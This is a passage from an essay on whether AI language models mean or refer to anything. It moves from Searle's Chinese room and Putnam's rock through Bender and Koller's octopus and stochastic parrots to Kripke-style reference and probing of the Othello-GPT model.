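Pylyshyn posed a harder case in a commentary on Searle's article. Suppose surgeons replace the cells in your brain with chips, one by one, and each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. Pylyshyn wrote, intending it to sound absurd, that on Searle's view you would probably keep talking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

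The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. Surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each dead one, and Searle controls it by radio from the Chinese room. When a signal reaches the artificial neuron, a light goes on in the room. Searle looks up the light in his rule book and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases the right chemicals. Neither man knows about the other. With one neuron replaced, nobody would say that Otto had stopped understanding English. But the disease progresses until Searle is doing the work of all Otto's neurons, and it is hard to say at which neuron Otto's words lose their meaning.

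Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned this sort of case into an argument about conscious experience. He imagines watching a basketball game while chips replace his neurons one by one. If a being made entirely of chips would have no experiences, then his own must either vanish at one particular replacement or fade gradually. It would be very strange if a single neuron could switch all the colours he sees on and off. If his experiences fade instead, he would at some point be like Joe, who is halfway through the
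process. Joe sees the players' bright red uniforms as a tepid pink, but he says that the red is dazzling, because his neurons and chips all still affect one another as before. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences would not fade at all.

Joe's testimony doesn't help, because the chips guarantee that he will say his experience is as vivid as ever, whether or not it is. Chalmers relies instead on the fact that we find it hard to believe a rational person could be so mistaken about himself. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that one can avoid the conclusion if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole. He also notes that Chalmers's principle leaves open whether anything except neurons and similar cells could have the required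 organisation. Real neurons respond to hormones, to gases that diffuse through the tissue and to changes in temperature, and a device that responded in the same ways might have to be very like a neuron.

The argument is weaker still when applied to meaning. Halfway through, "the kettle is boiling" would have to mean less to Otto than it used to, which isn't so strange, since people half understand words all the time. Nor would Otto have to be wrong about himself, as Joe is. If his thoughts are losing their content, then so is his thought that he means what he says, and a thought without content can't be false. Chalmers can treat Joe as mistaken because he counts whatever plays the role of a judgement in Joe's head as a judgement, which Searle would reject. But the case does commit Searle to saying that a man could lose all his beliefs while his friends and doctors noticed nothing wrong and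 he passed every test of his behaviour.

### Living things

Biological views of the mind have drawn renewed attention since language models became fluent. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is the way we can separate a program from a computer. A neuron has to keep itself alive while it signals, and the two activities affect each other. Seth suspects that the most basic conscious experiences are closely tied to how a body regulates itself to stay alive. He therefore thinks current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious, though he allows that machines more like brains or living things might be.

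In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes the role a process plays in a system's computations from the physical mechanism that fills the role. If consciousness depends on the role, an advanced chatbot may be a better candidate for it than a simple animal, but if it depends on the mechanism, the animal may be, because its nerve cells work much as ours do. Unlike Searle in 1980, Block mainly aims to show that dependence on the mechanism is a real possibility that current theories of consciousness haven't excluded.

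Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system that processes information in complex ways. Since the two have always gone together, we can't tell from these examples which one matters. So we have reason to doubt anyone who is confident either that a computer could be conscious or that it couldn't.

Seth and Block are writing about experience, so their arguments apply to aboutness only if the two are connected. On Fodor's theory or Dretske's, a state can be about horses whatever it is made of and whether or not anyone feels anything. Seth's picture of life suggests a different connection, however. Things can go well or badly for a creature that has to keep itself alive, and this gives it a standard of success that nobody else supplies. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has failed by its own standard, while a classifier that calls a husky a wolf has failed by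 ours. But it is not obvious that only chemistry could give a thing such a standard, since Dennett's robot, which guards its sleeper for four hundred years, also has to find energy and avoid being destroyed.

### Whether aboutness needs consciousness

Searle came to think that a state's intentionality depends on its connection to consciousness. In 1990, and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he defended what he called the connection principle, that an unconscious state can be genuinely intentional only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. He started from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Someone who has never heard of H2O can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Searle held that no description of her behaviour or her neurons could capture this difference, because the same stuff would satisfy her either way. He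 thought the difference lay in how things seem to her. While she isn't thinking about water, there is nothing in her head but neurons, so he concluded that her unconscious desire is a desire for water only because those neurons can produce the conscious one.

Other philosophers have developed a broader theory that original intentionality comes from conscious experience. They call this phenomenal intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for it in 2002 with examples such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". You can hear this as a remark about relatives who visit, or about going to visit them. The sounds are the same, but what it is like to hear them changes with the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Horgan's 2013 conclusion that "genuine original intentionality requires the presence of internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character".

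The theory has difficulty with unconscious beliefs, such as the sleeping cook's belief that fire heats water. Searle can say that she would consciously think so if someone woke her and asked. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious belief is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about, so its content comes from the interpreter's conscious states. Angela Mendelovici denies that such beliefs have original intentionality and says that we ascribe their contents to ourselves. The last two answers surprisingly imply that most of a person's beliefs at any moment have only derived intentionality, like ink and road signs.

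Unconscious states also seem to affect behavior while they are unconscious. The cook, thinking about her son, reaches for the kettle where it usually stands and finds that the guest has moved it. It is natural to say that she falsely believed it was on the stove and that this belief guided her hand, even though she wasn't thinking about the kettle. The case isn't decisive against Searle, because she *could* have thought about it. But it is harder to see why that unused ability should give the belief its content, when the content already explains what she did.

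Another case is harder to explain for anyone who ties meaning to experience. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, but you have the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. You still reply "12", and you would have answered every related question correctly too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to suggest that the experience is irrelevant to whether you understood. If we have to choose, it seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had a peculiar experience than that you misunderstood it and gave the right answer by luck. Dennett similarly objects that Searle confuses having a meaning with being conscious of having one.

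Experience is probably one source of aboutness, as the case of Swampman and the tomato suggests. But these arguments don't show that it is the only source. If experience were the only source, we would have to settle whether a chatbot is conscious before we could settle whether it means anything, and Seth's and Block's arguments would apply directly.

### The wall that runs WordStar

The Chinese room had assumed that a computer really does manipulate symbols. Searle withdrew that assumption in March 1990 in a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). A computer physically contains voltages, and engineers decide to count one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0. They could use water instead, or cats pulling at gates to get at mice. Searle pointed out that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor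 has to have a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only has to have states that somebody can treat as symbols.

But then, he argued, nearly any object could count as running a program. The wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor. So on the usual definition the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running any program, including any the brain runs.

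Putnam had already tried to prove something similar in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), a surprising book from a founder of functionalism. His theorem concerns automata, which are machines described only by a list of states and the rules for moving between them. Take a set of traffic lights that changes once a minute, from red to green, from green to amber and from amber back to red. Now put a rock in the sun at noon and leave it for six minutes. Putnam assumed that such a thing is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences on it keep changing. Call whatever the rock goes through in the first minute *s*₁, in the second *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₆. Then define three further states:

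- The rock is in state R when it is in *s*₁ or *s*₄.
- It is in state G when it is in *s*₂ or *s*₅.
- It is in state A when it is in *s*₃ or *s*₆.

Between 12:00 and 12:06 the rock goes through R, G, A, R, G, A, which matches red, green, amber, red, green, amber. Under this description it has run the program for the traffic lights. A program with a million states would only need a longer list. If running the right program is enough to have a mind, then the rock has a mind. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* observes that, by the same reasoning, each of us would have every possible mind at once, since our brains would also be running all the other programs.

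### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have been in some other state that isn't on our list, whereas the traffic lights would have turned amber as usual. To run a program, a system must go from any state that matches one step to a state that matches the next, however it reached the first. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "*s*₁ or *s*₄" isn't a real state, because it is hard to say objectively which states are natural.

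Programs also include steps that aren't used on a particular run. Suppose the lights have a pedestrian button that makes the next light red whatever is showing, and nobody presses it during our six minutes. If someone had pressed it at 12:01, when the lights had just turned green, they would have gone to red at 12:02 instead of amber. For the rock to match, something would have to count as pressing its button, such as a tap with a finger, and a tap at 12:01 would have to put the rock into R. We have no reason to think it would, because we defined R by looking at what the rock did when nobody touched it.

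Chalmers admits that a little equipment answers these objections for programs with no inputs. Strapping a watch to the rock lets us define R, G and A by what the watch shows. The watch keeps going in any weather, so the sequence is reliable. A dial that stays where someone sets it accounts for states that don't come up on a given run, because its other settings provide other starting points. A scratch on the rock could serve as the dial. Anything with a clock and a dial runs every program that has no inputs, so running such a program can't be what gives anything a mind.

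With the button, the rock has to give the right result for every pattern of presses. If someone either presses or doesn't press in each of six minutes, there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns. The rock could still give the right results if every tap left a permanent mark. It would then end up in a different state after each pattern, and we could define R to include all the patterns after which the lights should be red. The marked rock resembles Block's table of conversations, with a separate entry for each history and nothing that connects them. Chalmers therefore argues that the programs relevant to minds have many parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with those physical parts influencing one another in the right way. A rock has plenty of molecules, but we have no reason to expect them to affect one another in the pattern of somebody's neurons.

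People still argue about the rock online. *caio petroncini's shortform* finds a simpler fault in the argument. Engineers fix what counts as a 1 in a processor before any program runs, but we can match the rock with a program only afterwards, when we know what the program did. Another post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, notes that by this method a list of whole numbers "implements" any computation, since step 1 matches the number 1 and so on. Both posts seem to me to make the same sound point, that whoever matches the steps of the program to the rock or the numbers has done all the computing.

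Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends part of Putnam's result against Chalmers. He claims only that over a limited time any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program working on a given input. He imagines a robot that is conscious while it runs such a program. Engineers could remove, one at a time, the instructions it doesn't use on that run. Everything that happens inside the robot would stay the same, yet by Chalmers's standard it would at some point stop running the program. Bishop finds it incredible that the robot's experience should depend on instructions it never used.

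This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for experience. It is much less of a problem for meaning, because it isn't strange for meaning to depend on things that don't happen. Whether a child who says "four" has added two and two depends partly on what she would have said if we had asked for two and three. Fodor's theory of what "horse" means is entirely about what would cause the thought in other circumstances.

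### What is left of the wall

Searle had anticipated much of this in the lecture, where he conceded that a tighter definition of computation, with proper causal relations between a program's states, would probably stop the wall from running WordStar. He thought this didn't matter, because a deeper problem remained. Even if we found a pattern in the brain that matched a program, he argued, it would be a computation only if somebody treated it as one. He compared this to finding objects in nature shaped like chairs, which wouldn't function as chairs unless somebody used them that way.

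He also concluded that programs explain nothing about how a brain works. A nail doesn't compute how far to travel into the wood, even though we could describe it that way. He admitted that we often explain a computer's behaviour by its program, as when we say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor and not another. But he argued that such explanations refer indirectly to the people who programmed the computer.

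That answer is hard to accept, because if the programmers all died tonight, the key would have the same effect tomorrow, and for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey objects more generally that even if physics doesn't mention symbols, it doesn't follow that symbols depend on observers. Physics doesn't mention tributaries either, and rivers had them before there was anyone to look. Chalmers's conditions for running a program don't involve users or interpreters, so whether something meets them is as much a matter of fact as whether a heart pumps.

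Part of Searle's point survives. Take a circuit with two inputs whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit computes "or". Larger circuits have the same ambiguity, because we can always swap the labels throughout and get a second consistent reading. The circuit determines how the voltages depend on one another, and a functionalist can say that this is all a mind requires, but it doesn't determine what the voltages stand for. For a chip in a shop, the designer's intentions do. If a machine's states are to stand for anything without a designer, something else has to determine what, such as the things outside the circuit that they respond to.

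## The octopus that learns English from a cable

A camera lets a machine connect words to the things in front of it, but most of the text language models learn from has no pictures. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means. (NLU is natural language understanding.) The best-known part of their argument is a story about an octopus.

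Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They discover that earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an underwater cable, and start sending each other messages. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at noticing patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything A says. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

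This works at first, because small talk about sunsets only has to sound like something B would say. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, but B used to praise A's inventions, so the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would have no useful answer, and that A would discover the deception if she survived long enough to notice it.

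The octopus is in much the same position as Harnad's learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, except that it sees people using words with each other.

### Form and meaning

By "form", Bender and Koller mean whatever we can observe of language itself, such as ink, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to convey. One expression can appear in several pairs, since the cook can use "The kettle is boiling" to report a fact or to get her guest to make the tea. The intents concern something outside language, and to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. We can set out their argument like this:

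1. To learn what expressions mean, a system has to learn which intents, or which things outside language, they go with.
2. A system trained only on form receives expressions but no intents or things.
3. Expressions by themselves contain no information about what they go with.
4. So a system trained only on form can't learn what expressions mean.

Bender and Koller use two tests to support the claim that expressions carry no such information. In the first, a model is trained on any amount of Java code, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping. They call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is their point, since the training data leave out what the model would need.

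The tests show that something is missing, but "no information" is too strong. People write about the world, so the patterns in their writing partly depend on what the world is like. Messages about rain tend to come before messages about wet firewood because rain wets firewood. An octopus that noticed this pattern would have learned something about how rain and wet firewood are related, even if it didn't know what either was. Bender and Koller themselves acknowledge that models learn "some reflection of meaning".

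They also point out that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it, and babies in another experiment learned to hear differences between Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a screen. This is good evidence about children, but we can't infer from it what a very different learner could do with far more text.

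The story contains a claim about behaviour and a claim about meaning, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the octopus will give itself away when A needs real help. The second is that the octopus doesn't know what the words mean, whether or not it gives itself away. Either could be true without the other. The man in Searle's room could give excellent advice about bears without understanding it, and B might understand every word of A's message but have no idea what to do with the sticks.

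### GPT-2 and the bear

Bender and Koller tested the claim about behaviour in December 2019 on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They gave it the start of a scene in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks a survivalist what to do. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear, run to the store and then give the bear the sticks. In another, the survivalist tells him to hold the sticks over his head so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. They also asked the model to continue "Three plus five equals". Four replies gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

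That prediction failed within months. In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in their test after seeing some worked examples. Today's chatbots answer Robinson's question with ordinary bear-safety advice, such as not to run.

Better evidence about how models handle requests for help comes from medicine. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested three models released in 2024 on descriptions of people with medical problems. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, in 56.3 per cent. When members of the public consulted the same models about the same cases, they identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and did no better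 than people who used whatever they normally would at home. So models can still fail people who need help, but unlike the octopus, they have something relevant to offer.

A defender of the prediction might reply that chatbots aren't pure language models. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, also warns against treating next-word prediction as a full account of the finished products. Those products have had further training, and many use tools or take images. Bender and Koller always accepted that a system might learn some meaning from photographs or labelled examples, so their argument applies to fewer systems than it once did. However, the further training, tools and images don't explain GPT-3's sums.

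I think the prediction failed for two reasons. First, the octopus had only heard two islanders chatting, whereas a model's training text includes a lot of advice on what to do about bears, and someone who has never seen a bear can pass on what a leaflet says. Second, language models answer many questions that nobody has asked before. Bender and Koller replied to objections like the first that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. That would be true if the only alternative to understanding were a table like Block's, but language models are not such tables.

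None of this refutes the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs trained on separate piles of text in two languages, without any translated examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about doing sums or answering questions about bears. This position is consistent and close to Searle's, but anyone who applies it to every task can no longer cite a model's failures as evidence that it doesn't understand.

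### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how probable the combinations are and without reference to meaning. The result looks coherent, they argue, because readers can't help treating fluent text as the work of someone with beliefs and intentions. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that English speakers see well-formed English and apply meaning to it.

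This was one step in a longer argument about harm. The paper also covers the cost of training large models, the prejudices in their training text, and the danger of publishing text that nobody is accountable for. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a program translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The Hebrew was fluent, so the police could not tell from it that the translation was wrong.

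Lin observes that the phrase "stochastic parrot" has since become a slogan that people treat as a complete theory of what these systems are. In a later blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender denies ever having said "AI is a stochastic parrot". She intended the phrase to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text.

The phrase is partly right as a description of how models work, since a model does pick each word partly by chance. But "haphazardly" suggests little order in the choice, and a model that continues a proof correctly has given high probabilities to very few continuations. The comparison with a parrot also differs from Brandom's. His parrot squawks "That's red" because it sees something red, but it can't connect the claim to any others. A model trained on text has the opposite problem, since it can connect "red" with "scarlet" and "coloured" but has never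 responded to anything red.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also infer that a model's text can't rest on communicative intent or any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This inference is weak because what develops inside a system can differ from what its training rewards. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for proving theorems, yet some people can prove them. Researchers have to examine the system itself to find out what training produced.

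Some recent critics make arguments that don't depend on how a model works inside. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning and responsibility lie entirely on the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. People decide whether its answers are correct and bear the consequences when they aren't. Fenoglio adopts Brandom's account, in which making a claim requires a certain social standing, and adds that no test of ability could show that a machine has it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might grant machines that standing. This seems to explain well why we can't blame a chatbot for a false statement in the way we can blame a witness. It is less convincing as an account of what makes words about something, since a toddler can talk about a tomato before she can defend what she says.

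### What "mortgage" means

*Meaning without reference in large language models*, a 2022 reply to the sceptics by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, argues that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Their reason is that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and in other transitions within a system. On their view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings. We can't tell from its training data or from what its training rewarded.

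The view is attractive for words like "mortgage". A mortgage is a loan that someone takes out to buy a house, and the lender can take the house if the borrower stops paying. Someone who can draw the right conclusions from this knows most of what there is to know about mortgages, and seeing one wouldn't help her much. Conceptual role also handles words for things that don't exist, like "unicorn", which people learn without ever seeing a unicorn. It seems to leave out more of the meaning of words like "red" or "coconut".

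Putnam gave a well-known argument that conceptual role can't determine reference. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers and taps seems just like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both drew the same conclusions from "This is water", but "water" referred to a different liquid on each.

If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, the books would say that most people are left-handed and that the heart lies towards the right side of the chest. An octopus that had only read books would find the new versions as consistent as the originals. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner discussed whether we could explain "left" to distant beings by signals alone, and called this the Ozma problem. This became possible in 1957, when physicists found that certain radioactive atoms emit more electrons in one direction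 than in the other, since we could describe the experiment. But the distant beings would have to carry it out, which the octopus can't do because it only has text.

So conceptual role probably leaves something out, at least for some words. But the octopus still knows that left and right are opposite directions, that a person facing you has them the other way round, and that two left turns leave you facing backwards. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that conceptual role accounts for much of meaning, and the example is compatible with that.

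### A secret number

Other researchers have developed a concession that Bender and Koller made about Java. Public code contains unit tests, in which a programmer asserts that a piece of code gives a certain result. A learner that could recognise these tests might learn from them what the code does. Ordinary text contains assertions too. Someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two expressions refer to the same animal, and people probably write true sentences of this sort more often than false ones.

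In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much meaning a learner could acquire from assertions alone. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer, which is more help than real text could give.

The learner's success depends on whether expressions keep the same value everywhere. In a language that contains only sums, "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent, and they prove that a learner can always master one. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one that has the same value as "2+6", which is "8". It also stops at "8" for "5+3", but at "9" for "4+5". It can therefore tell which sums are equal, although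 nobody has explained addition to it.

A variable breaks this condition. After "x = 2", the expression "x + 6" has the value 8, but after "x = 3" it has the value 9. Pronouns do something similar in English. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner must fail on some languages that break the condition. Suppose that M stands for a secret number, which might be infinite, and that the language contains programs that print whether some number is less than M. The learner can test whether "5 is less than M" has the same value as "true", and likewise for any other number. If the largest number it tries is 1,000,000 and the answer is always yes, M might be infinite or it might be 1,000,001. These two possibilities differ over whether 1,000,001 is less than M, but the learner's tests can't distinguish them. The same problem arises however many tests it runs before it stops.

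The proof is sound, but it shows little about what text in particular leaves out. A person on dry land who could ask only these questions would fail too, because no finite set of answers can distinguish an infinite number from a large enough finite one. The proof also requires the learner to get every case right. For numbers up to a million, twenty questions are enough to do that, because each question can halve the remaining possibilities and 2²⁰ is a little over a million. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds there.

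The positive result is also modest, because the learner has only sorted expressions into groups with equal values. Nothing it has learned connects the group containing "8" with the number eight, or with eight of anything. Bender and Koller would say that it still lacks meaning, since they define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language.

### The ant and the chain of names

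Perhaps a learner doesn't have to discover how words connect to things, because the words already refer to things when the learner encounters them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, drawing on work by Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke.

Putnam imagined an ant crawling across a patch of sand and leaving a track that, by chance, looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and wasn't trying to draw anything, and Putnam said the track doesn't depict him. Like the sentence that wind and tide left in the sand, the track only resembles something that refers.

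The track lacks the chain of speakers that, as Kripke explained in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), connects a name to the person it refers to. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends. The friends use the name in front of other people, who pass it on. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the man even if she has never met him and couldn't say what makes him different from anyone else.

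A speaker can refer to someone even if everything she believes about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, who has just read one sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, so when Luke texts a friend that Peano did, he says something false about Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his text would be true. Putnam similarly noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on people who know the difference. Using a word with the reference it has for others is called deference.

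Now suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read, and later prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its lack of experience is no reason to deny that "Peano" refers to Peano, since Luke has no experience of Peano either. The sceptic says that a model receives only form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this form has a history, which can determine reference whether or not anyone who uses the word knows about it. Reference therefore depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They think it may well belong to one, but don't claim to have proved it.

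This is a strong reply to anyone who says that reference requires seeing or touching. But Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's *words* refer, and set aside whether the *model* refers to anything by using them. The words on a tape of the cook's voice also have a history that leads back to a kettle. Such a history could give a model's output the derived intentionality of a library book without giving the model any intentionality of its own.

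Copying can't account for every case. Suppose you describe a stray cat to a chatbot, and it suggests calling her Marmalade and then uses that name. Nobody has used the name for this cat before, so there is no chain for the chatbot to join. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have called this the novel reference problem. Your accepting the name could be what gave it its reference, which works for the cat but is less plausible for a name that a program made up for a file and used for hours before any person saw it.

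### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" from people talking about the emperor and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, a causal chain connects the emperor to my use of the name, but that isn't enough to make me refer to him.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye press this point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They agree that Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything both true and substantial about him. But Luke can also *intend* to refer to Peano without that knowledge, so his ignorance doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. If a model has no intentions, its words are more like the ant's track than Luke's message.

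The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the view that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because it implies that Luke refers to Gödel. They find it more plausible that she must intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the word as her community does. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention, and ask only that we not demand more of models than of children, who refer successfully long before they can explain what a community of speakers is.

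They also offer a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and can send messages from his brain. In time he learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer, which is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so we readily grant that he has intentions. The example therefore doesn't help with a model, because whether a model has intentions is the point in dispute.

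Some evidence could bear on whether a model has anything like the intention to use words as others do. If you tell Luke that Gödel proved the theorem, he will say that he was wrong about Peano, not that he had been using "Peano" as a name for Gödel. Chatbots usually respond to correction in the same way, but that is weak evidence, because their training text is full of people doing so. A harder test, based on the aardvark example, would be to tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is the name of your aardvark, and then ask a mixture of questions about what Napoleon eats and where Napoleon died. To do well, it has to keep track of whose use of the name it is following, and return to the usual one when you change the subject.

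The model could still succeed through a clever use of nearby words, so it would help to look inside it. Researchers might find an internal state that differs depending on whether the model is following common usage or yours. If changing that state switched every later answer from the aardvark to the emperor and left the model's other abilities intact, the state would play at least part of the role that Kripke assigned to an intention. If researchers found only separate associations between "Napoleon" and nearby words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's comparison with the ant would look much stronger.

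## The language model that learned Othello from lists of moves

Researchers can look inside a model for such states because they have all of its numbers. A large model has so many that it is hard to know where to start, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a small model of a simple domain, the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns putting discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

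Othello-GPT is built like a chatbot's model but has only eight layers and a vocabulary of sixty "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. It trained on 20 million games, each a list of squares in the order the players filled them, and its task was to predict the next square. It had only these lists to learn from, and they don't state the rules or mention a board or the colours of the discs. Anyone who wants to know the colour of the disc on E6 after thirty moves therefore has to follow every change since the start.

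The model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not memorised the games. There are far too many possible games, and when Li and colleagues removed every game with one particular opening from the training set, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. But the model might have learned a large collection of rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which, with nothing inside it that corresponded to a board.

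### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a board inside the model. A probe is a small separate program that receives the numbers from one layer of the model and learns to classify each square as empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, or roughly one square per board. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent when trained on a model that still had its random starting numbers.

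A probe alone shows only a correlation. It might pick up a trace of the board that the model never uses, just as the mud on a postman's boots may tell a detective which streets he has walked down, though the postman doesn't use the mud to find his way. The probe might also work out the position itself, since the list of moves determines the position and a powerful enough probe could compute it from anything that preserved the list. The untrained model partly addresses this second worry, because it also preserves some information about the moves, and the probe could do little with it.

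Li and colleagues tested whether the model used its internal representation of the board by changing that representation. They paused the model in the middle of a game and adjusted its internal activity until the probe, which reads the board from that activity, showed, say, a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. Then they let the model continue. If the edit had had no effect, the predicted moves would have contained 2.68 mistakes on average for the edited board, counting both illegal moves that the model included and legal ones that it left out. They contained 0.12. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 mistakes instead of 2.59. Its training had included nothing like those positions, so the model can't have been recalling what usually comes next.

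The probe that worked was a small neural network. Simpler probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's numbers, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than which are black or white, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With those labels, a weighted sum gave the right answer for up to 99.6 per cent of squares. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers at each layer, after which the model made 0.10 mistakes on average.

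This makes it much less likely that the probe was working out the board itself, since a weighted sum is too simple to follow thirty moves of trapped discs. It also shows that we can't tell exactly what a state is about from a successful probe. The researchers chose "black" and "white" as the first probe's labels, and it did very well even though the model divides up the discs differently.

### Getting a square wrong

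We don't usually say that a tree represents its age, because nothing in the tree uses its rings and the rings can't be wrong. Othello-GPT's inner board is a better candidate for a representation because the edits show that the model uses it, though not for everything. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board was. The model seems to have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares, but editing the board still changed its moves in those positions.

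The edits also give a case that looks like error. The list of moves puts a white disc on E6, the inner board has a black one, and the model predicts a move that is legal only if the disc is black. A teleosemanticist can say that the inner board is literally false. Training preserved the inner board because it led to correct predictions, which happened only when the board matched the position. A researcher caused the mistake, but a person can also be mistaken when a surgeon stimulates their brain.

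A mistake the model made on its own would be better evidence. The probe's version of the board differs from the real one by about one square at a time, and in each case either the probe has decoded the model's internal state incorrectly or the model is representing the board incorrectly. If the model then predicted an illegal move that would be legal on the probe's version, the second explanation would be much more likely.

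### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

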